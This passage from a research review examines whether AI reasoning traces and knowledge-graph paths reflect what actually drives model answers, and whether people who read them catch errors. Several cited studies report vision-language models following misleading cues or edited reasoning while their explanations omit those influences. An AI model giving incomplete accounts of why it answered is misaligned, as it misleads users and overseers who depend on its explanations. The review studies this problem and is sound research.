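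*When to Trust* (2026) uses similar changes to decide how far to trust an answer. Its system alters the retrieved paths, generates alternative answers, and chooses a final one based on its support and stability. This may be a sensible way to find correct answers, but stability is not evidence that a path mattered, because a model that has memorized an answer will give it after almost any change to the graph.

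*Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) shows a similar tension. It tests several retrieval systems on graphs with missing links or with false but believable triples. The false triples drew most of the systems away from the evidence they needed, but the paper's own system, CS-RAG, performed almost as well as before. CS-RAG checks whether it has enough evidence and, if not, looks for more in the original text. This helps users when the graph is wrong, but an answer recovered this way depends partly on the text, so a user who sees only the graph path will not see all the evidence behind it.

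## Does the written reasoning produce the answer, and does it use the image?

When a model reasons in writing about a picture, researchers have to test both whether the answer depends on the written steps and whether the steps depend on the picture. In the toy bear example, a researcher could change "bear" to "penguin" in the reasoning and see whether the answer "hibernate" changes. To test whether the steps depend on the picture, the researcher could replace the bear in the picture with a toy penguin and see whether the model writes "penguin".

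Whether a trace produces the answer and whether it uses the image are separate questions. A model might write "bear" because the question mentions winter, without using the picture, and then base its answer on that word. It might also describe the bear accurately and still answer "ski". These cases are hard to tell apart from the text alone. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models asked about a picture they were not given described one that would support their answer, and that these descriptions looked no different from those of real pictures.

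### A false statement in the reasoning

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested both links at once. They gave ten open-weight models 3,000 questions, divided equally among photographs, charts and images of maths problems. They started each model's reasoning with one false sentence about the image and let the model continue. The image stayed in the input, so the model could use it to correct the sentence.

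In one photograph, a person wears a black cap. When asked the cap's colour, a model called Kimi-VL answered "black", but it answered "red" when the researchers began its reasoning with the false statement that the cap was red. When they kept that statement but replaced the photograph with a written description of the scene, the model answered "black" again.

For each model, the researchers counted only questions that it answered correctly both unaided and after a true sentence. As a control, they also tried a neutral sentence that only promised to examine the image carefully. These are the averages for the ten models:

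| Questions about | Correct after neutral sentence | Correct after false sentence | Gave the answer the false sentence implied | Correct after false sentence, with text in place of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% | 86% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% | 79% |
| Maths problems | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% | 87% |

The photograph results show that the text influences the answer. A neutral sentence did little harm, while a false one in the same place moved 46.0% of the answers to the alternative it implied. The models could answer all these questions from the picture alone, so the errors also show that they did not check the text well against the picture. Even on questions that a model had answered with a probability above 99%, it recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time on average, so doubt about what the picture showed doesn't explain the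 errors.

The last column shows that the models could correct errors in their reasoning. With written evidence, nine of the ten recovered more often on the photograph questions. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 40% to 95%, while Qwen3.6-35B fell from 59% to 52%. Written evidence makes the check easier because the model can compare two sentences without first extracting a colour from a picture. Lyu and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the better results on charts, where a false value conflicts with a printed number. In a photograph question, a false colour is harder to spot because a red cap is as believable as a black one.

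An attention heat map would have given the wrong impression of these failures. In two models, attention was denser on the object in question than on the rest of the picture even when the model gave the false answer, by a factor of 1.5 in one and 3.9 in the other. The models were processing the right part of the picture, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned a conflict.

The written reasoning did not always determine the answer, either. The reasoning ended with the false answer in 2,914 cases, but the model still gave the correct one in 742 of them. More than half of all recoveries left the false sentence uncorrected above the correct answer.

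The researchers tried adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence. This raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points, but it led some models to reject true statements. Training on examples of successful checking worked better, raising one model's recovery across all three kinds of question from 61.1% to 88.4%. Training on the same questions with true statements raised it to 69.6%.

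### When models contradict themselves

Lyu and colleagues wrote the false sentences, so their results don't show how often a model's own mistakes have the same effect. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, looked for contradictions that four models had written on their own. In 42% of the traces, the model described the same detail in two incompatible ways and did not mark either as a mistake. For example, one model correctly wrote that a beach sign pointed left, later wrote that all the signs pointed right, and based its answer on the later statement.

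When a correct description came before a wrong one, the answer agreed with the wrong one 68.9% of the time. The later description might only have reflected an answer the model already favoured, so the researchers added both descriptions to the end of the trace and varied their order. Accuracy was 82.8% with the correct description last and 20.9% with the wrong one last. When they added a sentence pointing out the disagreement without saying which description was correct, accuracy with the wrong description last rose to 66.6%, while accuracy with the correct one last hardly changed. The models evidently had enough information to choose correctly in many of these cases.

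Looking at the image again does not reliably help. In the same study, models' later descriptions were no more accurate than their earlier ones. In tests reported in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), researchers swapped the picture partway through the reasoning. The more of the earlier reasoning the researchers kept, the worse the models did at re-examining the new picture, and models built for long reasoning declined most. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) attributes such failures to models reusing evidence they have already written down instead of extracting it again.

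*Visual Scaffolding* (2026) describes a design that inserts parts of the model's internal representation of a picture among the written steps. When researchers replaced all the inserted parts with others from the same picture, accuracy on counting problems fell from 55.5% to 2.4%, so these answers depended on the visual steps. But in 33 of 96 examples from a separate check, the model wrote the same words after a replacement and then selected a different part of the picture, so the words did not record the change.

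### Rules that models state and then break

A model can also describe a picture correctly and give an answer that contradicts the description. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, showed five models line drawings with varying amounts of colour added. Each model had to state how much of an object must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour, and then name the object's colour. GPT-5-mini set the minimum at 50%, noted that an apple was mostly white, and answered "red".

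GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a familiar colour. It did better with plain shapes, and its estimates of how much colour a drawing contained were close to the truth, so poor perception does not explain the failures. Four of the five models sometimes named an object's usual colour when the drawing contained no colour. They seem to have relied more on what they had learned about the object than on the picture or the written rule.

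People did not follow their own rules exactly. Those who stated a rule before seeing the drawings required 60% coverage on average, but began to name the colour at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas. Familiar colours did not affect people's answers, so their errors did not follow the models' pattern.

### Editing medical reasoning

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions about X-rays and other scans. After each model gave its reasoning and answer, GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as whether an abnormality was present, and predicted the answer that should follow from the edited reasoning.

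The researchers returned the edited text in two ways. In one, a new prompt presented it as "Evidence" and told the model to trust it. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would be, so that the model had only to add the answer. A model might follow the "Evidence" version out of deference to the instruction, so they also ran it without the instruction. This table gives the share of answers that changed:

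| Text given to the model | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded evidence with no clinical change | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Edited evidence, with instruction to trust it | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited evidence, without the instruction | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| Edited evidence, with the instruction and a blank grey image | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| Edited text in place of the model's own reasoning | 76.2% | 61.6% |

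Rewording had little effect, so the clinical detail caused most of the changes. The instruction accounted for about a sixth of MedGemma's changes and apparently none of LLaVA-Med's. When the edit replaced the model's own reasoning, 73.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 61.6% of MedGemma's changed to the predicted one. Bhowal and colleagues consider this the stronger test because the model cannot treat the text as another speaker's claim. However, they ran the control for deference only on the "Evidence" version.

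The scan did little to keep LLaVA-Med from changing its answer. Replacing it with a grey rectangle increased the share of changed answers by only 2.4 points, compared with 12.4 for MedGemma. Edits to LLaVA-Med's own reasoning that changed whether something was present produced the predicted answer in 86.0% of cases, but swaps of left and right did so in only 17.2%. There were only 29 such swaps, but a clinician who read "left lung" in the reasoning could not assume that the answer depended on the side.

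LLaVA-Med may have followed so many of the edits because its reasoning sometimes just stated the answer. The reasoning averaged fewer than 11 words, and one example reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence already answers it. Changing "enlarged" to "normal" then tests whether the model will repeat a conclusion, not whether it reasons from one step to the next.

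Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, provide evidence that this distinction matters. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 questions about recoloured photographs, along with a written hint and marks on the picture that both pointed to the same wrong answer. They then put different texts before the model's answer:

| Text before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 |
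| Reasoning the model wrote with the misleading cues | 3 of 50 |
| Reasoning it wrote without the cues | 30 of 50 |
| Only the answer it gave without the cues | 38 of 50 |
| Reasoning it wrote without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

The answer alone helped more than the reasoning did, and the reasoning without its answer barely helped. Someone who tested only the 30-out-of-50 version might have concluded that the model had followed a good argument. The edited reasoning was mostly general remarks about how to approach the question, so more informative steps might have helped. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment with invented facts is less open to this objection, because their model still had to combine the altered step with other facts to reach the predicted answer.

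### Whether the text mentions what mattered

Other tests leave the reasoning alone, change the input, and check whether the text mentions the thing that affected the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with about 5,300 pairs of pictures that differ by one object, such as a backpack. For each pair, the researchers measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

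shift = ½ × sum of the absolute changes in probability

If the probability of "yes" fell from 0.7 to 0.4 and that of "no" rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the shift would be 0.3. The score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. A score of 0 means the explanation mentions influential objects no more often than unimportant ones.

All eight models did better when they answered before explaining than when they reasoned first. Their average was 0.303 rather than 0.200 on one set of questions, and 0.264 rather than 0.129 on the other. This is surprising, because an explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it.

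Some of the gap may come from the measurement. In a control with one model, the researchers had the image editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, redrawing alone produced an average shift of 0.079, more than half the 0.138 from removing an object. When it answered first, the average shift was 0.035 for redrawing and 0.096 for removal. Reasoning first may make the answer more sensitive to trivial changes in the picture, which would weaken the correlation even if the text reported the removed objects accurately. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning modes where they could, so the scores may not apply to those modes.

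A simpler version of the test gave nearly every model a score above 0.85 out of 1. It counted a failure only if removing the object changed the top answer and the explanation did not mention the object. Most removals left the top answer unchanged, so even a poor explanation usually passed.

A model can also mention an influence and still follow it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 drawings of coloured polygons that it could answer questions about correctly. When they added marks endorsing a wrong answer, it gave that answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the marks. When they added a written hint as well, it gave the wrong answer 49 times, but only 6 explanations mentioned neither cue. Counting only unreported influences would show a large improvement, even though the answers got worse. Most of the explanations that mentioned a cue mentioned only the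 written hint, though the marks alone had misled the model on most drawings. Newer models have the same problem on some tasks. GPT-6 Luna followed both cues on 19 of 22 questions that required comparing pictures, and never mentioned either.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict among these findings comes from differences in what was measured. LLaVA-Med's answers usually followed its edited reasoning, GPT-5-mini's often broke its stated rule, and explanations written too late to affect the answer scored best on the test with removed objects. Bhowal and colleagues tested whether the text affects the answer, while the removed-object test checks whether the text reports an influence from the picture, and an explanation can do either without the other.

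In Lyu and colleagues' test, the model could keep reasoning after the false sentence and possibly correct it. LLaVA-Med had to answer immediately after the edit, which is one reason to expect more of its answers to follow the edit.

Several of these tests included Qwen3.5-9B, so differences between models can't explain all the disagreement. The model gave the answer implied by a false sentence on 57.3% of the photograph questions, but it followed its own colour rule as little as about 20% of the time for familiar objects in their usual colours, which competed with the rule. A single faithfulness score for a model would hide this difference in how strongly text influences its answers.

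Models also differ on the same test. When their own reasoning contained a false sentence about a photograph, ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered 16.2% of the time and Gemma-4-26B 84.0%. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence into the user's question, Gemma-4-26B's recovery rate fell to 37%, while ERNIE-4.5-VL's rose to 62%. How a model handles a user's claims is therefore a poor predictor of how it handles its own reasoning.

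### Following influence back to the input

Some researchers measure which parts of the input affected the output, regardless of what the written reasoning mentions. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VTRACE, a method that ranks the words of the prompt and small patches of the image by their influence on the response.

VTRACE begins by measuring how much each word or patch contributed to every later word through the network's attention. It subtracts the average contribution of all patches from each patch, and does the same for words, so that only what is distinctive about each one counts. It then adds up the direct and indirect routes:

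total influence = direct link + all two-link routes + all three-link routes + …

The strength of a route is the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose a patch showing an officer's cap has a direct link of 0.1 to the answer. It also has a link of 0.5 to the word "wearing", which has a link of 0.4 to the answer. A third route runs through the word "badge", with a link of 0.6 from the patch and 0.5 to the answer. If every link counts in full, the total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, 0.5 of which is indirect. These link strengths are invented, but the example is real. The cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct influence, 51st by its strongest route and 2nd when VTRACE counted every route.

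Text tends to score higher than images in such calculations, so VTRACE rescales the two. It blanks out the picture, the prompt and then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the original response drops each time:

picture's share = ½ × (drop without picture + drop without both − drop without prompt)

If the drops were 2 without the picture, 3 without the prompt and 6 without both, the picture's share would be 2.5 and the prompt's 3.5. VTRACE would then scale the patches' scores so that they made up 2.5/6, or 42%, of the total.

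To test the ranking, the researchers removed the highest-ranked pieces first and measured how quickly the original response became less probable. They also removed everything and then restored the pieces in the same order. On six sets of visual problems, VTRACE's average score beat the next-best method's by 18.0% for removal and 7.1% for restoration. Most of the benefit came from the indirect routes. The calculation took about a quarter of a second.

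The main test covered the whole response, including the reasoning. A patch could therefore rank highly because the model needed it to describe a cap, even if the answer did not depend on the cap. VTRACE also ranks only the image patches and words in the input. For the toy bear, it might pick out the round ears and the word "winter", but it cannot rank the fact that bears hibernate, which comes from the model's weights.

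### Searching for enough evidence

Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, look for a small set of evidence that is enough to reproduce a prediction. Their main example is a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die, using 24 hourly records of vital signs and laboratory results along with passages from radiology reports. The search starts with none of these and adds one at a time. It keeps the eight best sets at each stage and gives each set a score:

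score = confidence in the original prediction + closeness to the original probability − 0.05 × number of items

Suppose the full model estimates the risk of death at 0.86, and the estimate from a set of five items is 0.82. The closeness would be 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and the score would be 0.82 + 0.96 − 0.25 = 1.53. The closeness term prevents the search from choosing only the most alarming records and exaggerating the risk.

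With five items, the model distinguished patients who died from those who survived almost as well as it did with everything, scoring 0.800 against 0.806 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Across six prediction tasks, including one about computer faults, five items preserved at least 98% of the full score. For the main task, the predicted risk differed from the original by 4 percentage points on average.

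The selected set can expose a bad prediction. In one case, the model predicted that a patient who later died was at low risk. The search showed that it had relied on stable oxygen levels and ignored signs of reduced consciousness. A separate language model predicted the death correctly and cited those signs, but its explanation would have misdescribed the model under investigation.

Another example in the paper shows how an explanation can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. With eight hourly records, the confidence in the prediction that a patient was at high risk was 0.840. The search then added a passage from a report about fluid in the lungs, and the confidence fell to 0.833. Nnamdi and colleagues present the passage as useful clinical context, and it may help a doctor understand the case, but it did not help reproduce the prediction.

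Tree-of-Evidence comes closer to a witness than VTRACE does, but it does not guarantee the smallest sufficient set. The set is also incomplete, because findings from the latest chest X-ray and heart tracing are always available to the model and the search never tests whether the model needs them. The method relies on a model that processes the hourly records and reports separately and then adds the results, so the method would need changes to work on a vision-language model that combines its inputs from the start.

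Even a perfect set of evidence would not show the steps that lead from it to the answer. A witness is also a set of facts, but it comes with a query that shows how they combine. Tree-of-Evidence can show that a drop in oxygen and a sentence about fluid in the lungs are together enough for a prediction, but the rule that combines them is still inside the network. VTRACE can show that an image patch influenced a word and that the word influenced the answer, but its links, like those in a circuit, have only strengths, not named relations.

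## What an inspectable path costs and whether people can use it

A path of named relations is easier to read than a list of influential image patches. It is worth the effort if the graph can answer enough questions and if people who read its paths catch more mistakes. Researchers have measured the first condition far more often than the second.

### Why graph systems get questions wrong

Wang (2026), in *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Semantic Alignment*, sorted one system's errors by cause. The system has a language model with 8 billion weights search Freebase step by step, much as Think-on-Graph does. Wang found four causes. The model misread the question, or it gave a current answer when the test expected an outdated one. In other cases the graph contained a usable path, but the model ignored it and answered from memory, or the search discarded it. Wang counted only the last two,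 and counted them together:

| Test | Questions | Errors | Errors where the system ignored or lost a usable path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 3,000 | 2,217 | 763 (34.4%) |
| WebQSP | 1,678 | 457 | 122 (26.7%) |
| WebQuestions | 2,055 | 818 | 252 (30.8%) |
| GrailQA | 1,016 | 347 | 107 (30.8%) |

If the four causes cover every error, misread questions and outdated answers account for the other 66–73%. The scheme has no category for missing facts, unnamed entities or wrong links, so it can't show how common those are.

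Outdated entries can also inflate a graph system's test score. If the answer key lists a celebrity's former spouse, a model that names the current one loses the point, while a system that returns the old entry from the graph gets it.

In one example, Freebase stored the location of the palace of Knossos under a relation called "location.location.contained_by", but the model gave that name a score of only 0.04, so the search dropped the path. Wang added a second score based on the similarity between the question's and the relation's embeddings, and accuracy on CWQ rose from 25.8% to 43.2%. The search can drop an entity that appears only as a code for a similar reason.

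Researchers usually study missing facts by deleting some. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed about 30% of the links supplied with each of 1,050 questions, choosing the links in four ways. Answer quality fell most when the missing links were close to the answer. Removing links around the starting entity often made no difference and sometimes helped. The number of facts in a graph is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular question can be answered from it.

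A system can also guess what is missing. XoG, which El Khatib and Difallah (2026) describe in *Explore-over-Graph*, first estimates which relations an entity ought to have:

plausibility of a relation = times entities of this type have it / times they have any relation

Suppose someone asks who is married to the Prince of Wales, and the graph has no spouse for Prince William. People often have spouses, so XoG considers that relation, uses embeddings to propose entities that might fill the gap, and has a language model choose among them. The path would run from Prince of Wales to Prince William to Catherine. A reader needs to know that the last link is a prediction. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a system can add a correct link that no source supports, and therefore measures correctness and support separately.

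Wrong links are a particular problem in graphs that models build from documents. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) describes off-topic triples, contradictions and duplicate entities in such graphs. In a test on medical questions, material retrieved through a graph scored 38.5% for relevance, compared with 62.9% for material from plain text. Removing 40% of low-frequency triples did not lower accuracy, which rose slightly from 64.85% to 65.28%.

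### What a graph adds and how long it takes

*Find The Gap* (Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) reports an early comparison that used questions about pictures and kept the language model fixed. One question is about a picture of people playing with a frisbee and asks how the people are related to the object introduced in 1948. The answer, "try to catch", requires one fact from the picture and one from a knowledge graph.

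They gave davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, a caption of each picture and added facts from the knowledge graph, from a scene graph (a set of triples describing the picture), or from both. They did the same with a smaller network they trained for the task, which received the image's embedding instead of a caption.

| Facts added | Language model | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 15.4% |
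| Retrieved from the knowledge graph | 21.6% | 22.3% |
| Retrieved from the scene graph | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Retrieved from both | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| Exactly the facts needed, from both | 87.9% | 89.5% |

The knowledge graph alone raised the language model's score by 1.8 points, while the scene graph raised it by 17.6. Both gains are inflated, because the test's questions were generated from the same kinds of triples and people had written the scene graphs. When Barezi and Kordjamshidi generated scene graphs automatically, the share of cases in which the right visual fact ranked first fell from 60% to about 19%.

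The last row shows how much poor retrieval reduced accuracy, but even perfect retrieval did not guarantee an answer. With exactly the right facts, the language model answered 98.1% of questions that needed one fact and 80.7% of those that needed two. The trained network scored 90.5% and 88.6%, respectively.

Davinci-002 is long out of date, and current models process pictures directly. Recognition still limits their performance, as Ma and colleagues found when they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the names of the things in its pictures. In 2026, HANIA's triples added only 1.1 points on questions about pictures and text, far less than a scene graph added for davinci-002.

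Text questions can show larger gains. On CWQ, CCoR scored more than 20 points higher than the same language model using written reasoning without a graph. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. Sun and colleagues reported that Think-on-Graph raised ChatGPT's score on WebQSP from about 62% to about 76%. El Khatib and Difallah got 76.0% from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model in the same family, using written reasoning and no graph. Different prompts, model versions or marking could explain the difference between the two no-graph scores, but it is about as large as the whole gain credited to the graph.

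Newer models also have less room to improve with a graph, because they answer more questions correctly without one. In the same tests without a graph, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% on CWQ, 20 points more than GPT-3.5-Turbo. On WebQSP, it scored only 3 points more.

A search also takes time. Think-on-Graph can call its language model more than 20 times for one question. XoG used up to 33% fewer tokens than a closely related system that also plans its search. Ramkumar (2025), in *An Interactive Visual Paradigm for Knowledge Graph Question-Answering*, timed TRACE, a prototype that finds a path and draws it on screen. TRACE averaged 0.54 minutes on questions that needed one link and 1.70 minutes on those that needed three. Ramkumar judged that 84% of the one-link paths made sense as an argument, but only 70% of the three-link paths did.

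### People who saw graph paths

Ramkumar then showed TRACE to 12 students and researchers at MIT. Each answered six questions using a highlighted path, and the system's answer was wrong in three of the six. Ten of the 12 dealt correctly with the wrong answer when the path had one link, eight when it had two, and six when it had three. When the system was right, all 12 answered correctly on the shorter paths and ten on the longest. Paths were therefore least useful for catching errors on three-link questions, where the system made the most errors. No group worked without paths, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse with only the answers.

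*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* includes such a comparison. It describes TxGNN, a neural network that suggests existing drugs for diseases and displays paths through a medical knowledge graph. One path joins a rare disorder of water balance to the drug amyl nitrite through two genes and congestive heart failure. Some evidence suggests that the links in these paths matter to the predictions. When TxGNN used only the 15% of links it had marked as important, its performance barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When it used only the other 85%, its performance fell to 0.628.

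Twelve clinicians, clinical researchers and pharmacists judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions. When they saw the graph paths, their accuracy improved by 46% and their confidence by 49%, and they took longer to decide. This is the most encouraging result for graph paths, but 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so anyone who accepted all of them would have scored 75%. The published accuracy figure doesn't separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, so the experts may have caught more mistakes, or the paths may have persuaded them to accept more predictions. The review *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* adds that the study supports the paths' usefulness for interpretation but doesn't confirm the biological mechanisms they propose.

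*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) reports that persuasion was a problem when fourteen practitioners used LinkQ. In LinkQ, a language model writes a graph query, and the screen shows the query, a drawing of its path and the system's current stage. The researchers warned all the participants that LinkQ made mistakes, and they included questions it tended to get wrong.

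Some participants still found reasons to accept LinkQ's errors. When it answered that *Gladiator* had won the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one remarked that the film was old but wondered whether the sequel explained the answer. When it wrongly found no security vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, another reasoned that a well-supported browser probably had none. People with graph experience studied the drawing of the query and tended to believe the result if the drawing matched what they expected. One was certain of the answer before running the query. People with little graph experience almost never looked at the query first.

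Participants liked the diagram of LinkQ's progress most, and Li and colleagues think it was the most likely cause of the misplaced trust. Seven of the 14 did check answers by following links to the underlying entries. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the displays changed anyone's judgement.

### People who saw written explanations or sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to web pages, both, or neither.

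| Shown with Theta's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong when they guess. Explanations increased agreement in both columns. Sources were the only addition that clearly helped people reject wrong answers, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

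Participants rated the justification in explanations of right answers at 5.52 out of 7, and in explanations of wrong answers at 5.51, so their ratings did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ratings that people gave MINERVA's and MHGRN's paths may be just as unhelpful for this purpose.

People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. One such explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the result.

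Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested written reasoning itself. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
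|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Full written reasoning increased people's acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points but did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. This supports only half of the paper's conclusion that written reasoning makes people more willing to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points is about seven judgements.

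Participants in this study also did not necessarily judge answers better when they found an explanation helpful. They found the argument written afterwards helpful 83.0% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5%, although the argument had played no part in producing the answer. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Yet they judged only 55.8% of answers correctly when they found it helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't, perhaps because confusing reasoning made them usefully suspicious of the answer.

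### Finding a fault, checking an answer and reviewing thousands

A developer who wants to fix a system needs to know which component failed. The path shown to a user would not have revealed the Knossos error, for example. Wang found it in a log that included the rejected relations and their scores. This is one developer's success, and it doesn't show how often such logs help.

Long written reasoning seems harder to use for this purpose. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in such reasoning found it repetitive and badly organised, and lost track when the model corrected itself. They ended up searching the web or relying on their own knowledge. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a more demanding test of whether a trace helps with repairs. Participants point out the step where they think the reasoning went wrong,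 and the researchers measure how often the model then corrects its answer.

An expert checking a single answer has more time and background knowledge. Of the forms of trace in these studies, TxGNN's paths were tested most directly on experts, though the uncertainty about wrong predictions described earlier remains. None of the experiments compared a graph path with a source or a written explanation for the same answer, and none asked people to judge answers about pictures. We therefore can't tell from them which form of trace would best help a doctor check a model's reading of an X-ray.

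An auditor has to find a few bad answers among many good ones, but no participant in these experiments judged more than 16 answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and reviewers with sources reject right and wrong answers at the rates Kim and colleagues measured. They would reject 32 of the wrong answers and 239 of the right ones. Only about 12% of the rejected answers would be wrong, barely better than the 10% they would get by picking at random. Trained auditors would probably do better than members of the public answering deliberately difficult questions, but reading every trace would still take a long time.

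Software could do some of the sorting first. An auditor could use CCoR's log, for example, to begin with the answers that relied on the model's memory. The log would not identify answers that came from a wrong query or an outdated fact, so the auditor would still need to check a sample of the rest.
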